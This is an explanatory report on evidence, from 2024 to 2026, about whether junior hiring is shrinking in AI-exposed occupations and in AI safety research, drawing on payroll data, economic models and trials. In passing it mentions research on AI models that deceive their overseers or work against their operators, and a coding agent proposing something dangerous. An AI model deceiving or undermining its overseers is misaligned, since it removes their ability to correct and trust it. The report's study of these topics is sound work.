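# Are Entry-Level Jobs in AI and AI Alignment Research Shrinking? The Evidence from 2024 to 2026

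## What counts as a shrinking entry level, and who hires in AI safety

An entry-level job is paid work for someone with little or no experience in a field. Soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, similar chatbots became able to write code, summarise documents and draft text, which is much of the work employers used to give beginners. Economists have since studied whether employers now hire fewer beginners. The same question arises in AI safety, the field that works to reduce severe risks from AI, and in alignment research, the branch of AI safety that tries to make AI systems act as their developers intend.

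Studies of the wider labour market disagree about AI's effect on jobs. *Will AI Replace Juniors?* (2026) cites research from the United States and Sweden that found falling employment or hiring among young workers in the occupations most exposed to AI, and other research that found no distinct drop in junior hiring. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes studies of Denmark and the United States that detected no link between AI and total employment, and others that found losses concentrated among junior workers.

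AI safety organisations say they cannot find enough people, while newcomers to the field report repeated rejection. In *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships*, Garg wrote in December 2026 of spending months applying for short-term research posts in the field, "mostly unsuccessfully, so far". Both accounts can be true, because an organisation that lacks researchers who can run a project alone may not lack beginners, and every beginner it takes on uses some of its experienced researchers' limited time.

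### Where entry level begins and ends

An entry-level role is a paid position open to someone with about two years of relevant experience or less. Very few datasets record this directly, so researchers use proxies from the data they have, and the cut-off varies between studies.

Age is the most common stand-in for entry-level status. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, used payroll records and treated workers aged 22 to 25 as the young group. Lichtinger and Hosseini Maasoum (2025), as summarised in *A theory-based AI automation exposure index* (2025), instead compared junior with senior workers of any age. The two approaches classify some people differently. An age band includes a 24-year-old programmer who already has four years of paid experience, and it leaves out a 35-year-old physicist looking for a first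 job in alignment. AI safety draws many career changers like the physicist.

Job titles can also mislead, because employers label some jobs "entry-level" that require experience. Rutgers University–Newark's *Entry-Level Jobs That Don’t Require Experience* (2026) warns graduates about entry-level adverts that ask for two to three years' experience. Fidelity's recruitment site cites an older count of three million postings by the careers company Zippia, which found that 38% of the entry-level ones asked for at least three years. Both pages offer career advice, not research, and neither covers AI safety. Still, they show why the number of adverts with "junior" or "entry-level" in the title can hold steady while fewer of those jobs are open to beginners. Reading the stated requirements takes longer but gives a better answer.

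### Few, fewer, a smaller share, or harder to get

People who say the entry level is shrinking may mean that junior roles are few, that their number is falling, that they make up a smaller share of hiring, or that each one draws more applicants. Writers often treat these claims as the same. A hypothetical team shows how some of them can be true while others are false.

| | Earlier year | Later year |
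|---|---|---|
| All hires | 10 | 30 |
| Junior hires | 2 | 3 |
| Junior share of hires | 20% | 10% |
| Applicants for the junior posts | 100 | 1,000 |
| Applicants per junior post | 50 | 333 |

The team now hires three juniors instead of two, but their share of its hiring has halved, and an applicant's chance of getting in has dropped from 2% to 0.3%. The team could accurately report either that junior hiring has risen by half or that getting in has become more than six times harder.

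Each claim needs its own evidence. A single count from a job board can show that junior posts are few, but showing a decline takes a second count, made the same way at another date. Much of the data on safety teams lacks an earlier count. Calculating the junior share of hiring also requires figures for senior hiring, and that share can fall simply because a team has added experienced people. Application numbers can rise even when nobody new is looking for work. If every job seeker sends ten applications instead of one, employers receive ten times as many.

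The odds of getting a job matter most to a graduate choosing a career, while the absolute number of juniors in training matters most to someone worried about where the field's senior researchers will come from in 2032. A falling junior share is equally consistent with AI replacing beginners and with a shortage of supervisors.

### The employers and the jobs

Several kinds of employers hire for AI safety. The best known are the frontier labs, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which train the most capable AI models. Each has safety teams that work to reduce severe risks from the company's own systems or from AI generally. These teams are a small part of each company, so a lab's total hiring is a poor measure of its safety hiring.

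Nonprofits, funded largely by philanthropic grants, are another group of employers. METR measures what AI systems can do on their own, Apollo Research tests whether models deceive the people overseeing them, and Redwood Research works on "AI control", meaning safeguards that should hold even if a model is working against its operators. Government employers include the UK AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models, and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Some government jobs require citizenship or a security clearance, which excludes many newcomers regardless of experience. University groups and a few start-ups make up most of the rest. Junior roles in university groups are hard to count because a doctoral student may do a junior researcher's work in a position that was never advertised as a job.

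Three job titles are common in technical work. A research scientist chooses questions, designs experiments and interprets the results. A research engineer builds what the experiments run on, such as training code, test environments and tools for looking inside a model. In small teams, one person often does both jobs. A research manager keeps projects and people on track, which requires judgement about research but not being the team's best researcher. Research engineer sounds the most open to beginners, but employers also use the title for very senior people.

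Many newcomers first encounter the field through a fellowship, a funded and mentored research placement that lasts a fixed term and does not promise a job afterwards. GovAI, an organisation that studies how governments and companies should manage AI, runs typical ones. Its *Winter Fellowship 2025 Wrap Up* (2025) describes a three-month fellowship spent on a single research project and open to both early-career people and established professionals new to the subject. Its *UK Winter Fellowship 2026 Wrap-Up* (2026) adds that fellows work under expert guidance.

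Placements of this sort are not always for juniors. cleverhack's *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026), a directory for people outside the usual hiring channels, recently added a listing for an Anthropic Residency, which lasts six weeks to six months and is for established technical leaders. Fellowships also need to be counted separately from jobs, because if an organisation closed two junior posts and opened ten fellowships, more beginners would be doing research there but fewer would have a job.

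### How large the field is

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, a forum post from September 2025, is the fullest public headcount, though it is now more than a year old. It estimated that AI safety had about 1,100 full-time equivalent workers (two half-time workers count as one). About 600 did technical research and 500 did other work, mainly policy, governance and advocacy. The same author's estimate for 2022 was 400, including 300 in technical research. Some of the rise since then may come from a more complete list, because the author updated the dataset between the two estimates. Based on a fitted curve, technical staff grew by 21% a year from 2010 to 2025, and the number of technical organisations grew by 24% a year.

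Of the 70 technical entries on that list, 39 had five people or fewer. Taking on a beginner is a large commitment for a group that size, because it has at most five people to supervise them. The largest entry, the UK AI Security Institute, had 50 technical staff.

The total could be too high or too low. The author found organisations through web searches and an AI research tool, then estimated staff numbers from their websites. A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a university group listed with 10 people, said the true figure was about 18 and that many Chinese groups were missing. Someone at a Cambridge centre listed with 25 people thought perhaps a quarter of its work belonged in the count. The technical table also lists the nonprofit Apart Research twice, with 10 people in one row and 40 in the other.

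Estimates for the labs differ much more. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, a Bloomberg column from March 2026, argued that the people focused on making AI safe might fit on one transatlantic flight. Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, a digest of the column, gives Olson's count as roughly 373 full-time safety staff among more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4%. About 200 of the 373 were at OpenAI, where the forum post had counted 25 technical and governance staff combined. Six months of recruitment could hardly produce an eightfold rise, so the two counts must define "safety" differently, and Mentat complains that the column leaves it undefined. Using Olson's lab figures in the older total would bring the field to nearly 1,400. Either way, the field is small enough for a few organisations' decisions to noticeably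 affect its junior hiring.

### Stocks, flows and exposure

A headcount is the number of people in jobs on a given date, while hires and departures are counted over a period. If there are 600 technical safety staff and their number grows by 21% a year, the field adds about 125 net positions annually, across all levels of seniority. Employers would hire more people than that, because they also replace those who leave. The growth rate alone doesn't show how many of the new positions go to beginners.

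The distinction matters even more for statistics on young workers, because people leave an age band simply by having birthdays:

next year's stock = this year's stock + hires − departures − people who turn 26

Employment among young workers can fall even if no employer dismisses anyone. In an occupation with 100 workers aged 22 to 25, for example, where everyone joins at 22 and nobody quits, 25 workers might turn 26 each year and be replaced by 25 recruits. If employers cut recruitment to 20 a year, the number of young workers falls to 95 after one year and to 80 after four. Economists therefore track the hiring rate, the share of a group's jobs newly filled in a period, separately from the separation rate, the share that ended. Brynjolfsson and colleagues attribute the pattern in their payroll data mainly to reduced hiring.

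Unemployment figures can also miss slower hiring. In a March 2026 study of AI and the labour market, Anthropic noted that many young people looking for a first job have no previous occupation for the main US household survey to record. Others stop looking or return to studying, so they do not count as unemployed. Anthropic therefore also measured the share of people aged 22 to 25 who each month report a job they did not have the month before.

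To connect any of these changes with AI, economists need to know which jobs AI could affect. They use AI exposure, a score for how many of an occupation's tasks a language model (the kind of program behind ChatGPT) could do, or is observed doing. Eloundou and colleagues published a widely used scale in 2023. It gives a task 1 if a language model alone could at least double a worker's speed, 0.5 if the model would need extra software built around it to do so, and 0 otherwise. For example, authorising drug refills scores 1, though Anthropic had not seen anyone use its model Claude for that.

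Because of such gaps, Anthropic built a second measure from records of how people use Claude. A task counts only if a language model could in theory speed it up and Claude users do it often enough at work. A counted task gets full weight if Claude does it in the worker's place (automating use) and half weight if Claude helps a worker who still does it (complementary use). An occupation's score is the average over all its tasks, weighted by the time each one takes. If workers spent half their time on automated tasks, a quarter on assisted tasks and a quarter on tasks that don't count, the score would be 50% + 12.5% = 62.5%.

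Computing and mathematical occupations scored 94% on the theoretical measure but only 33% on the observed one. Computer programmers had the highest observed score, at 75%, while 30% of all workers, including cooks and lifeguards, scored zero. The observed scores are based on one company's customers, so they leave out work that people do with rival models.

Exposure scores apply to whole occupations, so a trainee programmer and a programmer with twenty years' experience get the same score. Studies of junior work must therefore also compare workers by age or seniority. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found their much-quoted 19% gap by comparing young workers in the most exposed two-fifths of occupations with young workers in the rest.

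Safety researchers are hard to identify in data of this kind. *Identifying the AI Development Workforce*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, notes that existing measures of the AI workforce often lump together roles that require different skills. An alignment researcher may help build AI systems, use them all day, and do tasks those systems could take over. The closest occupation with good data is programming, which also involves writing code but much less deciding what to investigate.

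## Why AI might reduce junior hiring: theory and controlled trials

The argument that AI will shrink entry-level hiring has two parts. Employers hire beginners partly to do work that is well documented and easy to check, and AI does a growing share of that work for very little money. AI also raises the output of people who know enough to spot its mistakes. So an employer who used to want three juniors for every senior might now want one or two.

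Even if every step of this argument is true, junior hiring may not fall, because an employer whose work gets cheaper may take on more of it. The evidence is also indirect. Researchers have modelled training, timed people at work, tested what they learned and asked managers about their plans, but none of the studies in this section measured hiring.

### Codified and tacit knowledge

Codified knowledge is rules and procedures that people can write down in a manual or database. Tacit knowledge is skill that people struggle to put into words and mostly learn by working next to someone who has it. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2025) uses investment banking as an example. Filling in a financial model is largely standard procedure, while choosing the right model and noticing an anomaly that the procedure misses take judgement. In alignment research,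 the comparable split might be between rerunning a published experiment on a new model and deciding whether the result means anything.

Some researchers build this split into their measures of AI exposure. *A theory-based AI automation exposure index* rates a task as low in tacit knowledge if entry-level workers can do it by following clear procedures, and as high if it takes years of experience. This assumes part of the conclusion, because juniors also do untidy work that no procedure covers.

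In *Will AI Replace Juniors?*, a survey experiment by Rost and Stephany, managers at 1,435 German firms said they would be more likely to use AI instead of hiring another entry-level employee when the work was standardised. Each manager imagined a lasting need for extra capacity. A random half read about standardised entry-level tasks, such as data maintenance and simple research, and the rest read about entry-level tasks that require judgement, such as preparing individual recommendations. On a scale from 1 to 5, managers rated their likelihood of using AI instead of hiring at 3.2 on average for the standardised tasks and about half a point lower for the others.

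Before reading either scenario, the managers also predicted how AI would affect their hiring over the next two years. Most expected no effect, but 31% expected to hire fewer entry-level people and only 5.5% expected to hire more. For experienced staff, 25% expected to hire fewer and 10% expected to hire more. Rost and Stephany had predicted that managers would want more experienced people, but on average the managers expected to hire fewer people at both levels. This doesn't fit well with the idea that AI makes senior staff more valuable to employers. However, these are stated intentions, and only about one in eight of the firms contacted ended up in the sample.

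### When training pays for itself

Employers take a risk when they teach people skills they can use anywhere, because a competitor can hire them away once they are good. In Silicon Continent's *The AI Becker problem*, the economist Luis Garicano describes how professional firms get round this by having trainees do useful routine work while they learn. A law firm can bill a first-year associate's contract review at $400 to $600 an hour, which covers the associate's salary and repays the firm for its teaching.

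Garicano and Rayo (2025) model this bargain in *Training in the Age of AI*. The trainee has no money and cannot reliably promise to pay later, so the senior person accepts menial work instead. The senior person also teaches slowly, because a fully trained person would leave. AI can do the menial work, so a trainee adds nothing until they know enough to outperform it. But AI can also make fully trained people more productive, which gives trainees more to learn and makes advanced trainees more profitable. In Kellogg Insight's *Are Apprentices an Endangered Species?* (2026), Rayo calls this a race between the two effects.

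Whether training stays as profitable as it was before AI depends on the ratio of a fully trained person's output to that of a novice who knows just enough to beat AI. If the ratio is above e (about 2.72), training is at least as profitable as before. Below e, it may be less profitable. The senior has less knowledge left to sell, training gets shorter, and further progress in AI can end training altogether.

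A stripped-down version with invented numbers shows where e comes from. Suppose a trained person produces $100,000 a year and everyone discounts the future at 20% a year. Trainees earn nothing until training ends, and afterwards keep all they produce. They can also walk out early and live off what they already know, so the firm has to teach just fast enough to make staying worthwhile. If training lasts T years, the firm's total gain in today's money is:

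gain = trained person's yearly output × T × e^(−0.2T)

Longer training gives the firm more years of free work, but the firm has to start the trainee at a lower level, where they produce less. The firm gains most from five years of training, with the trainee starting at 1/e, or 37%, of full output. AI changes this plan only once it lets an untrained person produce more than 37% of what a trained one does. Then the firm must start trainees at a higher level and can keep them for less time.

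| Untrained person with AI produces | Trained person produces | Ratio | Training lasts | Firm's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $20,000 | $100,000 | 5 | 5 years | $184,000 |
| $50,000 | $100,000 | 2 | 3.5 years | $173,000 |
| $80,000 | $100,000 | 1.25 | 1.1 years | $89,000 |
| $80,000 | $240,000 | 3 | 5 years | $441,000 |

If recruiting a trainee and settling them in costs $100,000, the firm stops training when AI raises an untrained person's output to $80,000 but leaves a trained person's unchanged. It keeps training if AI also raises a trained person's output to $240,000. The gain from training barely changes as untrained output rises from $20,000 to $50,000, then falls by roughly half by the time untrained output reaches $80,000. A firm like this could keep hiring trainees through years of AI progress and then stop quite suddenly.

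Garicano told Epoch AI, a research group, that the paper was pure theory and that he hoped others would measure the ratio. He also agreed that an estimate might be useless three years later. The model fits law firms better than AI safety nonprofits, which have no clients to bill. Still, a nonprofit benefits from a junior researcher who runs experiments and cleans data. If AI agents do that work, whether training a junior is worth a senior researcher's time depends on what the junior will contribute later, quite possibly at another organisation.

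Ide focuses more on which experts novices learn from. In the model, each expert hires several novices for the routine tasks that machines cannot do, and each novice ends up as skilled as the expert they worked for. Novices compete for places with the best experts, but their wages cannot fall below zero, so there are never enough of those places. When machines take over more of the routine tasks, the best experts need fewer novices, and the displaced novices go to weaker experts.

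In Ide's illustration, an expert has work for 1.7 novices before the new automation and 1.2 after it. Machines are twice as productive as novices at the newly automated tasks, and total output immediately rises by about 68%. But output here grows each generation by a factor equal to the square root of the number of novices each expert trains, so growth per generation drops from 30% to 10%. After three generations, output is slightly lower than it would have been without the extra automation.

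Nobody in this example loses a job, so a count of junior positions would not show the damage. The size of the effect depends on strong assumptions, such as novices copying their mentor's skill exactly. Ide has only anecdotal reports that graduates are moving to firms that once struggled to attract them. The evidence that mentors matter is stronger. At one Fortune 500 company, younger engineers who worked in the same place as experienced colleagues received more feedback and later wrote better code.

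### Why beginners can gain most and still get fewer jobs

Some of the best-known early evidence seemed to favour juniors. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied customer-support agents whose software suggested replies to customers. With the tool, agents resolved 15% more problems on average, and the less experienced ones gained most. The company introduced the tool in stages rather than assigning it at random. It did so before ChatGPT existed, so the study is now mainly of historical interest as a guide to what AI can do.

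A beginner's higher output does not guarantee a job. Suppose ten beginners each handle 100 enquiries a day, and an AI assistant raises that to 130. If the company still receives 1,000 enquiries a day, it needs only eight beginners. It needs all ten only if enquiries rise above 1,170, the most that nine can handle.

Studies like this one also compare beginners who have AI with beginners who don't, and all of these beginners already have jobs. An employer deciding whether to recruit a beginner could instead give AI to an experienced employee and not hire a beginner. The same productivity result could also raise junior hiring, if AI brought beginners close to an experienced employee's output at a beginner's wage. The trial cannot show which choice employers make.

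In earlier work that Ide summarises, Ide and Eduard Talamàs argued that AI mostly helps the least knowledgeable people if it cannot work on its own, and the most knowledgeable if it can. The customer-support tool suggested replies for a person to use. Coding agents now carry out long series of steps between instructions, so they are much closer to working on their own.

### What coding agents reward

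Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions that around 235,000 people ran with Claude Code, the company's coding agent, between October 2025 and April 2026. On average, users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but 20% of those about how to do it. Claude used the transcripts to rate each user's expertise at the specific task, so a senior engineer asking a first question about an unfamiliar programming language counted as a beginner.

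Novices reached verified success in 15% of sessions, compared with 28% to 33% for users rated intermediate or higher. Success counted as verified if the transcript contained hard evidence, such as passing tests. Claude took about 12 actions per instruction from an expert, compared with five for a novice. When a session ran into trouble, novices gave up without producing any code 19% of the time, compared with 5% to 7% for everyone else.

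These results support the premise that AI helps people more when they can judge its work. They lend much less support to the idea that only veterans benefit, because most of the improvement came between the novice and intermediate levels. A graduate who knows one area well might already be intermediate.

Anthropic compared sessions with similar kinds of work and similar estimated value, but it did not assign expertise at random. The expertise rating depended partly on whether the user corrected Claude or Claude corrected the user, so a successful session may have made its user look more expert. The records also contain no information about users' seniority or their employers' hiring.

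Anthropic surveyed 132 of its own engineers and researchers in August 2025 and interviewed 53 of them (*How AI is transforming work at Anthropic*, 2025). Those surveyed reported using Claude in 59% of their work, up from 28% a year earlier, and estimated that it made them 50% more productive. People are poor judges of this. METR found that experienced developers working on code they knew well overestimated how much AI had helped them. Anthropic's engineering records are firmer evidence. They show that engineers merged 67% more code changes per person per day after the company adopted Claude Code.

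More than half of those surveyed said they could fully delegate no more than a fifth of their work. They delegated tasks that were easy to check, self-contained or boring, and kept high-level design and decisions that needed "taste". This division is close to the one between codified and tacit knowledge, although several said it was shifting. A security engineer recalled Claude proposing something clever but dangerous, as a very talented junior might, and it took experience to recognise the problem.

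In the interviews, one senior engineer said the tools made junior colleagues more productive and more ambitious in the projects they took on, but another employee said junior people came to them with questions less often. If juniors pick up tacit knowledge in those conversations, they could be getting less training without any fall in the company's output. The survey did not cover hiring. Its figures date from when staff were using Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, so they probably delegate much more work to AI now.

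### Whether AI help slows learning

If juniors learn less when they use AI, training them becomes a worse investment. In the trial closest to junior technical work, Shen and Tamkin asked 52 software developers to learn an unfamiliar programming library and randomly chose who could use AI. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) reports that the AI group scored 17% lower on a later quiz and did not finish significantly faster.

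The quiz gap was 0.74 standard deviations, and *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) adds that the people who delegated the work to AI scored lowest. Access to AI was assigned at random, so it probably caused the average loss. But participants chose how to use the tool, so we can't tell whether delegating caused the lowest scores.

Results from other trials differ, even in direction. Fan describes one with about a thousand high-school mathematics students. An ordinary GPT-4 tutor improved their practice results by 48% but lowered their later exam scores by 17%. A version that gave hints instead of answers improved practice results by 127% and did not detectably harm exam scores. In a separate trial with 211 people, Contractor and Reyes found that access to an AI assistant raised unaided test scores by 0.27 standard deviations, and most of the gain remained a week later. GPT-4 is old now, but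 the difference between hints and answers probably matters at least as much with a stronger model that can do more of the work.

Comparisons without random assignment are weaker evidence. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), a study of logic puzzles, found that people who had asked for AI help later solved 3.42 items a minute unaided, compared with 3.86 for people who had not asked. Weaker solvers may have asked for help more often, which could explain the difference.

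For employers, this suggests that how trainees use AI matters more than whether they have it. A firm could respond by no longer training juniors, because they learn too little, or by changing the work it gives them. Garicano suggested to Epoch AI that firms might hire fewer trainees and teach them by having them review AI output. None of these trials followed people into jobs, so they cannot show which response is more common.

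### How cheaper work could create junior jobs

The main counter-argument is that when code costs less, employers commission software that was not worth writing before, so they may need more beginners even if each project uses fewer. There is some evidence of this extra work at Anthropic, where staff estimated that 27% of the work they did with Claude would not otherwise have been done. It included documentation, testing and small internal tools, which sound like traditional junior tasks. But existing staff did this work with Claude, so it did not necessarily create vacancies.

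In Ide's model, automation can also increase the number of places for novices. If it saves enough of an expert's supervision time, the expert can run more projects and take on more novices. New kinds of task that only people can do have the same effect. The gain disappears if AI is barely better than the novices it replaces, or if checking the remaining human work still takes most of the expert's time. The second condition could easily apply to safety teams short of experienced supervisors.

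*Automation, Learning, and Career Dynamics* (Afrouzi, Blanco and colleagues, 2026) models both forces together. AI takes over tasks that beginners would have learned from, but it also helps managers create new tasks. Where people learn a lot on the job, the same economy can settle into either of two states. In one, cheaper AI leads to more entry-level tasks, faster learning and better managers, who then create more tasks. In the other, cheaper AI pushes learning on the job towards zero. Firms earn about the same profit in both states, so they have little private incentive to move towards the better one.

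*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) describes a bad outcome, the "missing junior loop", in which experts become scarce because nobody practises on routine work. It also raises the possibility that AI simulations provide better practice than ordinary jobs. If so, the supply of experts might recover without a recovery in paid junior posts.

AI's effect on junior hiring depends heavily on which tasks it automates. Autor and Thompson (2026) argue in *Beyond Job Displacement* that automating an occupation's simpler tasks leaves fewer, better-paid experts, while automating its hardest tasks opens the occupation to more people at lower pay. *Expertise*, an earlier paper, found this pattern in past automation. Claude Code may be automating some tasks of both kinds. In sessions that produced code, people outside software occupations reached verified success 29% of the time, close to the 34% for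 people in them. That makes technical work easier to enter, but as much for experienced accountants and managers as for new graduates.

Ide judges that generative AI has so far displaced more junior work than it has created, perhaps because the tools save too little time or because experts can supervise only a limited amount of work at once. Ide bases this judgement mainly on employment records, including the payroll data that Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen analysed.

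## Payroll records of young workers in exposed occupations

The payroll data behind Ide's judgement come from ADP, the largest payroll company in the United States. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, the Stanford economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used these data to track employment by age and occupation up to June 2026. The title suggests that young workers might give an early warning about AI, as canaries once warned miners of gas.

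Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no widespread loss of jobs. Employment at the firms they studied grew by about 6% between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026. Even in the most exposed occupations, it grew by about 4%. But employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in exposed occupations is now 19% lower than if it had kept pace with that of workers the same age in other occupations. The researchers describe what happened and say they have not measured how much of it AI caused.

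### Who is in the data

Ordinary surveys are too small to follow young people in a single occupation. The main US household survey covers about 60,000 households a month, but it includes only 23 to 48 software developers aged 22 to 25. The ADP sample has 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month. Fewer than a tenth are aged 22 to 25, but that is still hundreds of thousands of people.

Firms regularly join and leave ADP, so total employment in its records partly reflects how many customers it has. The economists therefore kept only firms with records for every month from January 2021 to June 2026. This probably biases the sample toward growth, because firms that survive that long tend to be growing. Employment at these firms rose by 6.3% after November 2022, compared with 3.1% for US payroll employment as a whole. The sample also overrepresents large firms and manufacturing, and underrepresents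 retail and hospitality.

ADP matches more than 7,000 job titles to standard occupations, and the economists sort these occupations into fifths using the exposure scale from Eloundou and colleagues. The most exposed fifth includes software developers, accountants, receptionists and chief executives. Lawyers and graphic designers are in the next fifth, while cleaners, plumbers and home health aides are in the least exposed. The fifths contain similar numbers of occupations but different numbers of workers. On the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries dashboard*, which updates the main results every month, the most exposed fifth has 38% of the sample's workers and the least exposed has 6%.

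About 30% of the records have no job title. Where possible, Brynjolfsson and colleagues fill the gap with the same worker's earlier or later occupation. Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell by 12% with these gaps filled and by 8% without. The general pattern is the same either way, as they point out, but a third of the 12% fall depends on filling the gaps.

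### How the 19% is calculated

Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and grew by about 10% in the other three. The exposed occupations began with about 57% of workers that age. For every 1,000 young workers at the start, the changes were roughly these:

| Workers aged 22 to 25 | November 2022 | June 2026 | Change |
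|---|---|---|---|
| Two most exposed fifths | 570 | 507 | −63 |
| Other three fifths | 430 | 473 | +43 |
| All occupations | 1,000 | 980 | −20 |

If the exposed occupations had also grown by 10%, they would have had 627 young workers instead of 507. The shortfall of 120 is 19% of 627. The same calculation in one line is:

kept-pace gap = 1 − (0.89 ÷ 1.10) = 19%

The 19% therefore combines an 11% fall in exposed occupations with growth in the others, and total employment at this age fell by only about 2%. The measure also counts a switch between occupations twice. If 50 of the 1,000 young workers had taken less exposed jobs instead of exposed ones, and nothing else had changed, exposed employment would have fallen from 570 to 520 and other employment would have risen from 430 to 480. The kept-pace gap would have been 18%, even though all 1,000 still had jobs.

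Growth in less exposed jobs made up for only about two-thirds of the fall in young workers' employment in exposed jobs, so their total employment fell. Employment in every older age group rose over the same period, by as much as 11% for people aged 35 to 40.

Employment of workers aged 35 to 49 grew by about 10% in the two most exposed fifths of occupations, much as it did in less exposed occupations. A general slump in exposed occupations is therefore a poor explanation for what happened to young workers, because it should have affected older workers too.

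### Why earlier versions said 13% and 16%

The first version of *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025), released in August 2025, gave a gap of 13%. The November version raised it to 16%. The economists changed their method before producing the later figure of 19%, so the three figures can't be read as a steady rise.

The 13% and 16% figures come from comparing young workers in more and less exposed jobs within the same firm in the same month. A company-wide hiring freeze affects both groups alike, so this comparison removes its effect and leaves only the extra decline in exposed jobs. The 19% figure has no such adjustment. The same unadjusted gap was 15% in data to July 2025, so it has widened by four percentage points in eleven months.

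The older percentages also slightly overstated the fall. The November 2025 text gives the estimate as 15 log points, a unit economists use for proportional changes. A fall of 15 log points is about 14%, while a rise of the same size is about 16%. The August 2025 estimate for the most exposed fifth was likewise closer to an 11% fall.

The within-firm estimate has since become weaker. In an appendix to the August 2026 revision, Brynjolfsson and colleagues apply the original rules for choosing firms to their updated data:

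| Fall relative to the least exposed fifth, ages 22 to 25 | August 2025 version | August 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Most exposed fifth | 11% | 5% |
| Next most exposed fifth | 10% | 12% |

The 5% fall is no longer statistically significant, meaning that a difference of that size could easily arise by chance. With looser rules that admit more firms, the falls are 7% and 11%, both significant. The economists say these estimates are sensitive to how they match job titles to occupations and fill in missing ones.

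These details, all disclosed in the paper, affect how much readers can rely on the 19% figure. The headline figure now comes from the raw comparison, and the adjusted comparison gives a smaller and less stable estimate. If exposure to AI is the cause, it is also odd that the within-firm fall is larger in the second most exposed fifth of occupations than in the most exposed fifth.

Newer data show the decline continuing. In *Canaries Dashboard*, a monthly bulletin from ADP's research arm, Richardson reported that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in highly exposed jobs was 3% lower in July 2026 than a year earlier. It had been shrinking year on year for 34 months. The month before, Richardson had reported an annual fall of 4.3% for June, but one slightly better month is little evidence about the trend.

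Workers in their late twenties are starting to show a similar pattern. In July, employment of 26- to 30-year-olds was down 2.1% from a year earlier in highly exposed jobs and up 1.8% in the least exposed ones, a difference of 3.9 percentage points. For 22- to 25-year-olds the difference was 3 points. Someone who was 24 when ChatGPT came out is now 27 or 28, so part of the difference among older workers could come from people whom employers did not hire in their early twenties and who are still missing from the payroll.

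### Fewer hires, with no rise in departures

To measure hiring and separation rates, Brynjolfsson and colleagues counted a hire whenever a firm's payroll included a worker who was not on it the month before, and a separation whenever a worker dropped off it.

Since 2022, separation rates for young workers have fallen in both the most and the least exposed occupations, and at least as much in the most exposed. A wave of AI layoffs would have had the opposite effect. Hiring rates also fell, and a gap in hiring rates opened between the most and least exposed occupations. The number of workers turning 26 or changing occupation did not shift enough to explain the result.

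The difficulty for graduates is therefore getting a first job. Those who already have one are, if anything, leaving less often than before.

Slow hiring could produce some of this pattern even if AI had no effect. Warehouse workers may start at 18, while accountants usually start after university, at 22 or later. If all employers cut recruitment equally, occupations that hire graduates would lose more of their 22- to 25-year-olds. The economists reply that they see a similar divergence among workers aged 18 to 21, and in occupations where few people have degrees. In both groups, the usual starting age differs less between exposed and unexposed jobs.

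Employers do not seem to have cut young people's pay instead. Base pay has changed similarly in exposed and less exposed occupations, and starting pay for young recruits shows no clear link with exposure. However, the data exclude bonuses and shares, which make up a large part of pay in many technology jobs.

### Where AI does the task and where it helps

If AI is responsible for the decline in young people's employment, the decline should be largest in occupations where AI does tasks in a worker's place. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested this with Anthropic's data on whether people use Claude to automate their work or to complement it. Pasting error messages into Claude until a program works counts as automating, while asking it to explain an idea or check finished work counts as complementary.

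The economists compared occupations on automating use, complementary use and total use at the same time. An increase of one standard deviation (a measure of how much occupations typically differ) in automating use was associated with employment growth about 10 percentage points lower for 22- to 25-year-olds. The difference was 4 points for ages 26 to 30 and under 1 point for people over 50. Complementary use had no clear relationship with young people's employment, but was associated with growth about 2 points higher for workers aged 41 to 49. Claude records from September 2025 to April 2026 gave similar results.

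Brynjolfsson and colleagues consider this their most direct evidence about the mechanism. It is more specific than the basic exposure result, because interest rates or remote work would not obviously hurt young people most in the jobs where Claude users delegate whole tasks. But the categories are rough. General maintenance and repair workers have one of the highest shares of complementary use, yet it is very unlikely that Claude keeps them employed. The results were similar when the researchers excluded occupations that hardly use Claude.

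The geographic pattern is also consistent with the AI explanation, though other explanations fit it too. Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI fell by about 19% in the states where people use Claude most, and the fall was smallest in the states with the lowest use. The fall was 21% in the West and 7% in the South. States with heavy Claude use probably also have more technology companies, which cut back after the pandemic for other reasons.

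### Young software developers

Brynjolfsson and colleagues reported in the November 2025 version of their paper that, by September 2025, employment of software developers aged 22 to 25 had fallen nearly 20% from its peak in late 2022. The August 2026 appendix extends their chart to June 2026. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab dashboard, last updated in October 2026, shows large declines for the youngest developers, modest declines for the next-youngest groups and growth for everyone older.

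AI probably doesn't explain the whole fall in employment among young developers, because much of it came before AI was good at software engineering. The best AI systems solved 4.4% of the problems in a well-known software engineering test in 2023, and 71.7% in 2024. According to ADP Research, the United States employed fewer software developers in January 2024 than six years earlier. Technology companies had hired heavily during the pandemic and were cutting back. A tax change in 2022 also stopped companies from immediately deducting the cost of developing software. The economists attribute the fall to several factors.

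The wider pattern does not depend on developers. In the panel of firms going back to 2021, young people's employment grew 19.3 percentage points less in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth. The gap is 19.0 points excluding all computer occupations and 16.6 points excluding technology firms. Something has also held back young people's employment in customer service and office work. This does not establish why young developers in particular did badly, since their occupation could have had its own slump on top of a general one.

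### Interest rates and remote work

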